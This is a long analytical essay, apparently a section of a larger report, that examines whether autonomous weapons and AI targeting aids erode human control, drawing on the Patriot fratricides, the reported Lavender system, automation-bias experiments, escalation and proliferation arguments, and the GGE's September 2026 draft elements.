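The argument about bad categories is more of a rival to the view that handing force to machines is the main source of risk, because it applies to any strike based on the same profile, even if a person approves it. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* extends the group's objection to AI-driven targeting more generally, and calls for rules to stop such systems from being the main basis for life-and-death decisions. If the profile is at fault, requiring a person to approve each strike will help only when that person has better evidence than the profile provides and enough time to consider it.

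## Can people lose control while they still approve each strike?

In Article 36's thought experiment, an operator fires whenever a light comes on, approving every strike but contributing almost nothing to the decision. Some critics think real armies are drifting towards this. They say that focusing on the critical functions means looking too late in the process, because other people, and increasingly software, may have determined what a weapon will hit long before anyone presses a button.

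This criticism challenges the claim that handing force to machines is the main source of risk. If people can lose control while still performing the critical functions, much of the danger may remain even without a handover.

### Who chose the target?

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and took part in targeting courses and wargames to find out how armed forces choose what to attack. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) points out that NATO staff list and prioritise targets in the second of six phases and decide which weapon to use only in the third. Most target selection is therefore over before anyone picks a weapon, so a rule about what weapons may select will not affect it. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

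Ekelhof's best-known example is the pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud, which Jensen used to argue that the law does not require a human analysis. She draws a different lesson from it in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. When a mission comes up during a flight, she adds, the pilot may not even know what type of target it is. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions than to argue at length about whether this pilot has meaningful control. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) develops her argument and concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do.

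Ekelhof's argument can be reassuring or alarming. If careful people have examined the compound beforehand, it may not matter much that the pilot exercises little judgement. But if software takes over the work of the intelligence staff, human control could shrink a great deal while the pilot's job stays the same. Ekelhof thinks new technology could increase control by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield, or reduce it if armies adopt the technology carelessly.

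Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that the idea covers more than the person who approves each strike. According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, it was always supposed to include the processes and doctrine that armies use to manage war. This reply is fair for some supporters, but it makes the term even harder to turn into a rule.

A more serious objection is that control early in the process doesn't always last until the strike. Last week's analysis of a compound is still useful tonight because the compound stays where it is, but last week's analysis of a lorry may be worthless. Everyone in a long chain may also rely on a check that someone else was supposed to make. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, therefore nearly reverse Ekelhof's emphasis. They believe, based on the history of air defence, that the decisive factor is the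 interaction between operator and machine when the weapon is used.

### A minute with the Patriot

At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 types and found that, as designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to passively supervising them. Operators now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles": they have little to do most of the time, but then must judge in seconds whether a complicated machine has made a mistake.

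The American Patriot air defense system shows how this can go wrong. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies each as an aircraft or a type of missile, and two operators see the results as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself once they have readied it, and they have only a few seconds to stop it.

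During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F-18 in April, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no reply, and fired.

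British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The target profile was therefore flawed before the crew saw anything. The query system had also performed badly in exercises. But the US Army had become so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode since the 1991 Gulf War that it had cut the crews' training and used less experienced people. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not properly warned them that its classifications could be wrong.

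Bode and Watts say the United States used the Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. That makes the Tornado case the clearer example of people losing control while still approving a strike. The lieutenant could have refused, but almost all the information that might have justified refusing came from the system.

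Bode and Watts examined four systems because they had been involved in disasters, so we can't tell from their cases how often operators supervise such systems successfully. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft, which is a dreadful proportion but a very small sample.

The disasters do not all show excessive trust in machines, either. In January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew had heard that cruise missiles were coming, could not reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified it. If so, a frightened person made the mistake without being prompted by the software.

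The crew of the *Vincennes* may have trusted the machine too little when they shot down the Iranian airliner, but accounts differ. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. Bode and Watts cite the Pentagon's investigation, which found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left this to human judgement. On that account, the crew misread the system's data but did not overrule a correct identification.

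After the shootings in Iraq, the US Army required Patriot crews to get permission from air force controllers before firing. This gave people more control, but a former army researcher said it "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, because those missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

### Twenty seconds

Air-defence crews have little time to decide because missiles are fast. Staff who plan attacks on houses or suspected fighters can often take longer, so if they approve targets in seconds, that is more likely because of how their army has organised the work.

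In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war, according to Common Dreams. Another system, Habsora, also known as the Gospel, proposes buildings rather than people. Fortune (2024) remarked that most warnings about AI in war had been about Terminator-style weapons, and that Lavender was a different kind of danger.

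According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

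The Guardian, which also had access to the interviews, reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets, as Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI*. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in just over 200 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

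The army did not deny that Lavender existed. It said that the computer's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Much of this is compatible with what the officers described, because someone who glances at a name for 20 seconds and then authorises a strike has made the decision, at least formally. To rebut the claim that its officers were a rubber stamp, the army would have to show what they examined and how often they said no.

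The claims about review times are unverified and come from anonymous officers, whose accounts may be accurate for their own units but not for the whole army. It's unclear whether the 20 seconds was the entire review or the last of several steps. It's also unclear what the army counted as an error and how many people died because of errors.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that relies on a Washington Post article from December 2024, so it is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but doesn't settle the question. The footnote also doesn't address the allegation that officers had no duty to look at the underlying intelligence. An officer who spent 20 minutes looking only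 at the software's summary might not catch many more errors than one who spent 20 seconds.

The United States, like Israel, has sped up targeting. Its military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify possible targets. Before 2026, twenty people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In this year's war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Each person now handles far more of the work, so a lapse by one of them could affect many more strikes, though none of this shows that the Americans approved targets carelessly.

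### Planes on a screen

Reports from wars rarely show what an approver would have decided without the software, but an experiment can. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy.

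Each person had five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a plane whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most test rounds, the person then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

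In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, and their reaction to AI advice depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to become more willing to follow a machine when they learn a little about AI, then less willing as they learn a lot more.

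However, people can change an answer without being biased, because the advice may be right. The task was also difficult. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes people defer than about how often they defer when they shouldn't.

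Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the plane against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. For only those rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

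Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people more often trust machines too little than too much. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who had already answered correctly and so had no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, there should have been about 524 rounds with such advice, which is close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues counted.

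The lower error rate among cadets suggests that education may help, though it may also have other causes. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and they had chosen a military career. They were also students making ten decisions at a computer in about twelve minutes, with no lives at stake, so an officer in the fourth hour of a night shift might behave quite differently.

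Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, whichever description they gave, so the cadets were relying on a description that had no bearing on the advice's accuracy. This makes the result less comforting than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they see it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on an army's description of a system is reasonable if the description is accurate, but the Patriot's crews also believed what their army had taught them about the system.

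### Why people agree

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for a careless approval. In an eight-hour shift, an officer can review 1,440 proposed strikes at 20 seconds each, but only 48 at ten minutes each. An army that wants hundreds of targets a day from a small staff therefore cannot review each one carefully, even if its regulations require it.

More time helps only if the approver has evidence to examine. Bode and Watts say that operators need to understand how the system works and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around the target, and be able to question the system's conclusion. Suppose a program flags a man because his phone was often near a militant's. If the approver sees only a name and a score, she can't tell, however long she looks, whether the man is the militant's brother or runs the shop downstairs.

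Accurate machines can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 99 good proposals in a row probably won't look very hard at the next one. The overall result may not be worse, since a more accurate machine also leaves fewer errors to catch. But an army can't expect to get the full benefit of both the machine's accuracy and the person's.

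Officers can also face pressure to approve the strikes a machine proposes. An officer who approves doesn't have to explain her decision, but if she refuses, she may have to justify it to a superior using evidence she hasn't seen. Her mistake will be obvious if she spares a commander who kills someone the following week. It will be much less obvious if she approves a strike on a shopkeeper, because he may be listed as a militant anyway. In ordinary life the pressure may favor refusing, since psychologists have found that people usually blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. Whether officers feel safer approving or refusing probably depends on what their army rewards.

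Some of this comes from procedures rather than individual bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. An approver bound by such procedures might know that the software makes mistakes and still have no way to act on that knowledge.

### A person who can refuse

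Defenders of decision-support systems reply that such a system isn't a weapon, and that the person who receives its output can reject the target, ask for more information or wait. Nobody can do this with a Harpy that has found a radar to attack, unless it has a link that lets someone intervene.

They can add that people have always relied on information they couldn't check. An article in Just Security argues that a fighter pilot firing at an enemy beyond visual range still has meaningful control, even with only seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people who use these systems to extend their own will can keep both control and responsibility. Decision-support software can also improve a decision. In ten minutes, an analyst with a good program may learn more about who lives in a house than one searching paper files.

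These are good reasons not to treat every targeting program as an autonomous weapon. There is also a diplomatic reason to keep the two subjects apart. Blanchard, Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI report that some people want the GGE to deal with decision-support systems because they raise similar legal and ethical concerns. The researchers warn that this could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and force the talks to start over. But that concern about the negotiations doesn't show that decision-support systems are less dangerous.

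The weak point in the reply is the word "can". Nobody would have physically stopped the Patriot lieutenant from refusing, but he couldn't recognise that this was the time to do it. The fighter pilot differs from an approver at a desk because the pilot usually knows where friendly and enemy aircraft should be, and has trained for years to interpret those sensors.

An army could test whether its approvers notice bad strike proposals. Airport security services test their screeners by occasionally inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. An army could likewise slip false proposals into its approvers' queue, with safeguards to prevent an actual strike, and count how many they caught. This would be more informative than the overall refusal rate, because an approver may rarely refuse simply because the software makes few bad proposals.

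### A handover in substance

The evidence counts against the claim that handing the use of force to machines is the main source of risk, if that claim is taken literally. A person fired at the Tornado. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, people authorised each bombing, and many of the same targets would probably have been attacked if the software had launched the weapons itself. An army could avoid the handover by having people approve strikes in this way, but the risk would be almost the same.

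Supporters of the claim could widen it to say that people have in substance handed over the use of force whenever they defer to a machine so completely that their approval is a formality. This is more plausible than the literal claim, and it fits the original worry about autonomous weapons, which was that nobody would consider the particular target. But it needs some limit, because a rule based only on the last person in the chain would also treat the role of Ekelhof's pilot as a formality, although people had examined the compound with some care.

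A better test is whether anyone, at any stage, has examined evidence about the particular target and had a real chance to reject that target. This reflects both Ekelhof's point that control is spread out and Bode and Watts's point that it can be meaningless.

| Attack | Does a person approve the strike? | Has anyone examined this target? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot bombing a compound through cloud | Yes | Yes, the targeting staff before take-off |
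| Patriot firing at the Tornado | Yes, within about a minute | Barely, beyond what the system displayed |
| Bombing a person marked by Lavender | Yes, reportedly in about 20 seconds | Reportedly little more than a check that the target was male |
| Harpy attacking a radar | Only the launch | No |

On this test, the Patriot and Lavender cases have more in common with the Harpy than with the pilot, even though a person approved the strikes. So the evidence extends the handover claim more than it refutes it. But it also becomes less clear when people have handed over control, because it is much harder to establish whether a person thought about a strike than whether they pressed a button. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that policies for reducing risk need a careful classification of the ways people can control military AI, and the difficulty of telling these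 cases apart suggests that this is right.

The wider claim still doesn't explain everything that may have gone wrong with Lavender. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and told their officers to go ahead, they were still in control of the software and had decided how many mistakes to accept. In that case, the officers under them may have had very little control, and a more careful approver would have obstructed the commanders' policy.

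An approval that is only a formality also differs in practice from no approval at all, because an army can improve it. If officers are approving targets without thinking, the army can give them fewer proposals, more time and access to the raw intelligence, which may improve its next strike. These changes can't help once a Harpy without a data link is in the air, because nobody can review its choice of target.

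## Do the greatest dangers come from speed, scale and spread?

An autonomous weapon could avoid every failure described so far and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose two armies each had thousands of weapons that hit only lawful targets. The armies might still end up in a war that neither government wanted, or one government might start a war more readily because few of its own soldiers would die.

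In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) make a full case for this view using two ideas from the Cold War. Arms-race instability means that each side builds more weapons in response to the other's new ones. Crisis instability means that the weapons give a government a reason to attack before it has checked its information. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons would worsen both. Heyns had raised similar worries in his 2013 report to the UN, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*.

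### Two programs and a book about flies

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two booksellers were using software that set their prices based on each other's. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one of the sellers noticed.

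Altmann and Sauer think something similar could happen between two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis. Each swarm's software has to respond to an attack in a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. Suppose one side's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and its drones fire. The other side's software correctly detects an attack and fires back, and within seconds the two countries are fighting. Engineers can't test for this beforehand, because rival armies don't test their weapons together.

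This theory is supported by imperfect analogies. The textbook's price took weeks to climb, and anyone who looked at it would have known something was wrong, so the problem was inattention more than speed. Altmann and Sauer's other example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, whereas no authority could impose a pause on two states in a crisis. But the pause that helped to end the crash was automatic and lasted five seconds. Armies could program pauses into their own weapons too, although a side that paused alone might lose its swarm.

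### Full auto

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, used to explore the problem. The players managed a crisis and conflict using crewed and uncrewed forces, and could choose how much autonomy their systems had. Some put their forces on "full auto" to signal resolve. Giving up control can do this by showing the other side that only it can still back down, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws his steering wheel out of the window.

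In one wargame, the signal led to a fight. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) reports that systems in autonomous mode met a situation the players hadn't anticipated and used force when the players didn't intend to. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the lead author, discussed how the game changed once people died in it and the machines escalated unexpectedly.

RAND calls the study exploratory, and its insights come from a single wargame. Someone has to decide how weapons that don't exist yet would behave in a game, so the escalation may partly reflect what that person expected. The game also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the same players would have fought without these weapons.

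A better experiment could randomly give some teams weapons that fire by themselves and others weapons that need a person's approval, then compare how often each group escalated by accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used a similar randomised design to vary what experienced national-security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI.

### Would a person have stopped it?

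People have sometimes prevented disasters that an obedient machine might have caused. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, gives two examples in a collection published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded satellite warnings of an American missile attack because of what he later called "a funny feeling in my gut". During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around Vasili Arkhipov's submarine. Its commander ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov refused to authorise it.

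People remember the Petrov and Arkhipov cases because they ended well, but Scharre also describes one that ended badly. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and bombed London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Germany responded with the Blitz. People made each of those decisions with hours or days to think. Two swarms might start fighting within a fraction of a second. Petrov and Arkhipov had longer than that, but an operator watching the swarms might not have time to sense that something was wrong.

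Scharre accepts that autonomy could sometimes give leaders more control, because a machine doesn't disobey orders. He also thinks purely defensive weapons would probably steady a crisis. If automatic guns can stop the first salvo, an enemy gains less by striking first. That seems right for a Phalanx protecting its own ship, but it is less certain for defences that cover a whole country, because a government might be more tempted to attack if it expected them to stop the enemy's weakened retaliation. Altmann and Sauer add that some defensive systems automatically fire back at the source of an attack, which makes it harder to say where defence ends.

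Another of Scharre's worries has more to do with communications than autonomy. If two governments agree to stop fighting, they may be unable to recall weapons searching for targets deep under the sea. But people can be out of reach too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander flew out and ordered him to stop. A reliable link would help end a war whether people or machines were fighting it. The Pentagon's policy requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions.

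Better links wouldn't help much with the two swarms, because nobody would have time to use them. But if a person had to choose each target, the swarms could fight no faster than their operators. So this danger does depend on handing the use of force to machines, at least if the operators would otherwise make real choices. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that a supervisor with a stop button isn't enough, because supervision becomes a formality as the weapons get faster.

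Even so, the harm is that two governments lose control of a crisis, which could also happen in other ways. Human operators under orders to fire at the first sign of an attack would be almost as dangerous as the software. A ten-second delay on both sides might make the swarms much safer, even if machines still chose every target.

### The fear of falling behind

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said his country would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events moved faster than people could react. He admitted that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer take this as a sign that even a reluctant state may hand the use of force to machines if it expects its rivals to.

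The same fear could lead states to cut testing. Suppose two armies each want to spend three years testing a new drone. If one suspects that the other will finish in two, it may drop a year of its own tests, and when the other finds out, it does the same. Both then have drones that are more likely to hit the wrong target, and neither has gained an advantage.

Work's remark is useful evidence of how officials think, but the argument about testing is mainly theoretical. Armed forces also skimp on testing when they aren't in an arms race. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested, partly because each one cost about $10,000. Many ran too deep or failed to explode, and the navy took until 1943 to fix the main faults. Altmann and Sauer note, however, that commanders have a reason to keep people involved, because a fast autonomous weapon that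 malfunctions could destroy their own forces before anyone intervened.

Once one state has these weapons, others may find them fairly easy to get. An autonomous weapon mostly needs a drone, sensors and software, whereas a nuclear bomb takes ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. People can also copy or steal software, and much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Altmann and Sauer note that the price of lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

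Armed drones give a rough idea of how quickly autonomous weapons might spread. Two countries had armed drones in 2001 and ten in 2016, according to Altmann and Sauer. Sauer put the number at 38 by 2021, of which 12 had carried out strikes, and added that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State also had armed drones. These figures may slightly overstate the growth, because Altmann and Sauer had warned that later versions of the list they used included countries with only development programmes or demonstrators.

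A group that wants to kill everyone in a market can use a much cruder autonomous weapon than a careful army, which needs software that can tell a soldier from a farmer. Altmann and Sauer thought that second-tier states, and perhaps armed groups, could already have built a crude one in 2017 by having an armed drone fire in response to a simple pattern-recognition program. But a group planning such an attack would probably find it easier to fly a drone by remote control if nobody was jamming the signal.

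Most of this would continue even if every state kept a person choosing the targets. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and armies today would still compete over drones, missiles and jammers. The drones in Sauer's count spread while people were still flying them. But neither side in a race would feel it must remove its operators because the other had removed theirs.

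In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such a race might also lead governments to restrict civilian AI research in the name of national security. That could happen whether people or machines chose the targets, as long as governments thought the research was militarily valuable.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

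Simmons-Edler and colleagues are most concerned about how wars begin. They argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes an offensive war politically easier to start, because fewer families at home lose someone. A powerful state could then attack a weak one with less opposition from its own citizens. Two powerful states might be more willing to risk small clashes, which could grow into larger wars. The argument doesn't depend on machines being cleverer than people or killing more civilians than people do.

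Altmann and Sauer make a similar argument, and add that autonomous weapons could be cheap as well as expendable. Swarms would also be hard to defend against because they could attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer think that none of these features would change much alone, but that together they would give governments a strong incentive to strike first.

Most of the evidence concerns drones flown by human pilots. For years the United States carried out strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where it would have hesitated to send many troops. Heyns thought that drones made it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. This evidence comes from observation rather than theory, but it concerns remote control. Scharre deliberately sets the argument aside in his UNODA paper for that reason. He wants to know what follows from letting machines make lethal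 decisions, and robots could reduce casualties without making such decisions.

Uncrewed weapons may also make a clash easier to stop. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit an American aircraft with 35 people on board but had chosen not to. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The absence of a crew may therefore have made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate. RAND's wargame also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

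It also seems odd to rely on soldiers' deaths to keep governments peaceful. Altmann and Sauer accept that keeping soldiers out of danger is good in itself. The fear of casualties can prevent wars that are worth fighting as well as ones that aren't. The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993 were one reason the United States was so reluctant to intervene when the genocide in Rwanda began six months later. A government with expendable drones might have done more to stop the killing, or it might have used them to intervene somewhere it shouldn't have.

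Putting a person back in charge of each target would leave much of this danger in place, because a pilot operating a weapon from thousands of miles away is already safe. Autonomy could still matter against a strong enemy. Remote control becomes difficult when the enemy can jam the signal, and a large war would need a great many pilots. If autonomous weapons removed both limits, a government might attack a well-armed neighbour without sending many of its own people.

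The war in Ukraine gives reason to doubt that this will happen soon. Both sides use enormous numbers of drones, yet hundreds of thousands of soldiers have been killed or wounded. So far drones have added to the infantry more than replaced it, and heavy casualties have not made Russia stop.

### Ten thousand drones

A militia that wanted to launch 10,000 armed drones at once would have to find and train 10,000 pilots if each drone needed its own, but only 100 if one person could direct a hundred drones. Sauer lists this among the military attractions of autonomy, since one operator might run dozens or even hundreds of weapons. A 2015 open letter warned that autonomous weapons would suit assassinations, the repression of populations and the killing of a particular ethnic group. Its signatories included about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

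The letter was a prediction, and there is still no confirmed case of a mass killing of this kind. In the best-known demonstration at the time, in October 2016, the Pentagon tested 103 tiny Perdix drones, which could fly in formation and make decisions collectively but were not weapons. Altmann and Sauer note that drones this small could carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, enough to kill a person but not to destroy a building.

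Large attacks are already possible without autonomy if the attacker has enough operators. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several airbases. President Zelensky said that the attack used 117 drones and the same number of operators. The bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so the attack threatened a nuclear power's forces with cheap conventional weapons, as Altmann and Sauer had feared autonomous swarms would do.

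Mass killing has usually required many people willing to take part. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, most of them with simple weapons. The organisers had to recruit, frighten or persuade them all. If a few hundred people with autonomous weapons could have killed as many victims, the organisers would have had far fewer people to win over.

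The people a government relies on sometimes refuse to attack their fellow citizens, which is a valuable but weak safeguard. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a general who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and found other officers, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Governments have also killed their own citizens with artillery, poison gas and hunger, none of which requires many people to look at their victims. Unlike these methods, autonomous weapons might let a few people kill selectively, by searching a crowd for particular faces or clothes. The software would make many mistakes, but a government willing to massacre a minority may not care.

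The ICRC worries that these weapons will spread to policing, partly because they could be used for repression. Having a person choose each target would limit the scale of attacks, since each one would take somebody's attention, but a quick approval would not limit it much. Requiring a real choice would slow the killing, and the government would have to find someone willing to make that choice.

Handing force to machines is dangerous because a government would not need soldiers to do the killing, so fewer people like Xu would be in a position to refuse. This danger has little to do with whether machines should decide who dies. If the government found 10,000 obedient soldiers to do the same killing, just as many people would die.

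## Which account of the problem do the proposed rules follow?

Each account of the problem suggests a different rule, so a draft agreement gives some idea of which accounts its drafters accepted. A diplomat who mainly feared swarms in the hands of dictators would want to limit how many autonomous weapons a state could own or sell. Someone who thought machines should never choose whom to kill would want a person in charge of each attack, and might not care much how many weapons there were.

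States now have something close to a draft. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which are non-binding passages that could later go into a treaty or a political declaration.

| Main problem | Rule that would address it | Elements of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine selects and attacks the target | Require human judgement and control | Require "control and human judgment" as a means of complying with IHL |
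| Users can't foresee what the weapon will do | Ban unpredictable weapons | Require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, but no longer mention predictability or reliability |
| The weapon looks for people | Ban weapons that target people | No such ban |
| People approve strikes without thinking | Regulate decision-support systems | Mostly outside the definition |
| Weapons spread and multiply | Limit numbers and transfers | No such limits |
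| People break rules that already exist | Apply existing law better | Restate existing law, with measures on legal review and accountability |

The definition in the elements is based on the handover, but most of the duties come from existing law.

### The definition

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) had called the ability to select a target without a person the "definitional core" of the June draft, and paragraph 25 retains it.

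Before the report's adoption, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put some interpretations on record. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. He also said that the exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects from within that class, he said, the weapon is autonomous.

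If the drones arrive to find that the tank formation they were sent to attack has scattered, the exception covers them while they attack the tanks the commander identified, but not if they start hunting for any tank in the area.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points to another difficulty with the proposed rules. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. They would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because in a modern network any of several sensors and programs might help find a given target. He thinks states may have to review equipment as part of a weapon merely because it could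 send information to one.

The looser wording could matter for targeting software. A program like Lavender, whose proposed targets go to an officer for approval, remains outside the definition. If an army connected the same program directly to a weapon that attacked those targets, the program would probably count as part of an autonomous weapon.

### Control and human judgement

Diplomats argued about human control until the last week. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

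American and Turkish diplomats have since used the phrase "control and human judgment" for the result. Read literally, the phrase requires a person's judgment but doesn't specify who or what exercises control. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, France takes it to confirm that people control the weapons, and Italy said the control could be direct or indirect. The ambiguity probably helped the text to pass.

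The requirement also treats human control as a means rather than an end in itself, as Ney's 2019 speech did. The chair told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement are there to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. That purpose would not satisfy people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity.

The elements also cannot require a person to choose every target, since that would ban every weapon that fits the definition, and they allow some of these weapons and regulate them. With a munition like the Harpy, the human judgement has to come before launch.

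### From July to September

The chair circulated a fuller draft on 7 July, which the ICRC described in its August working paper. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also required autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic and varied conditions and to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

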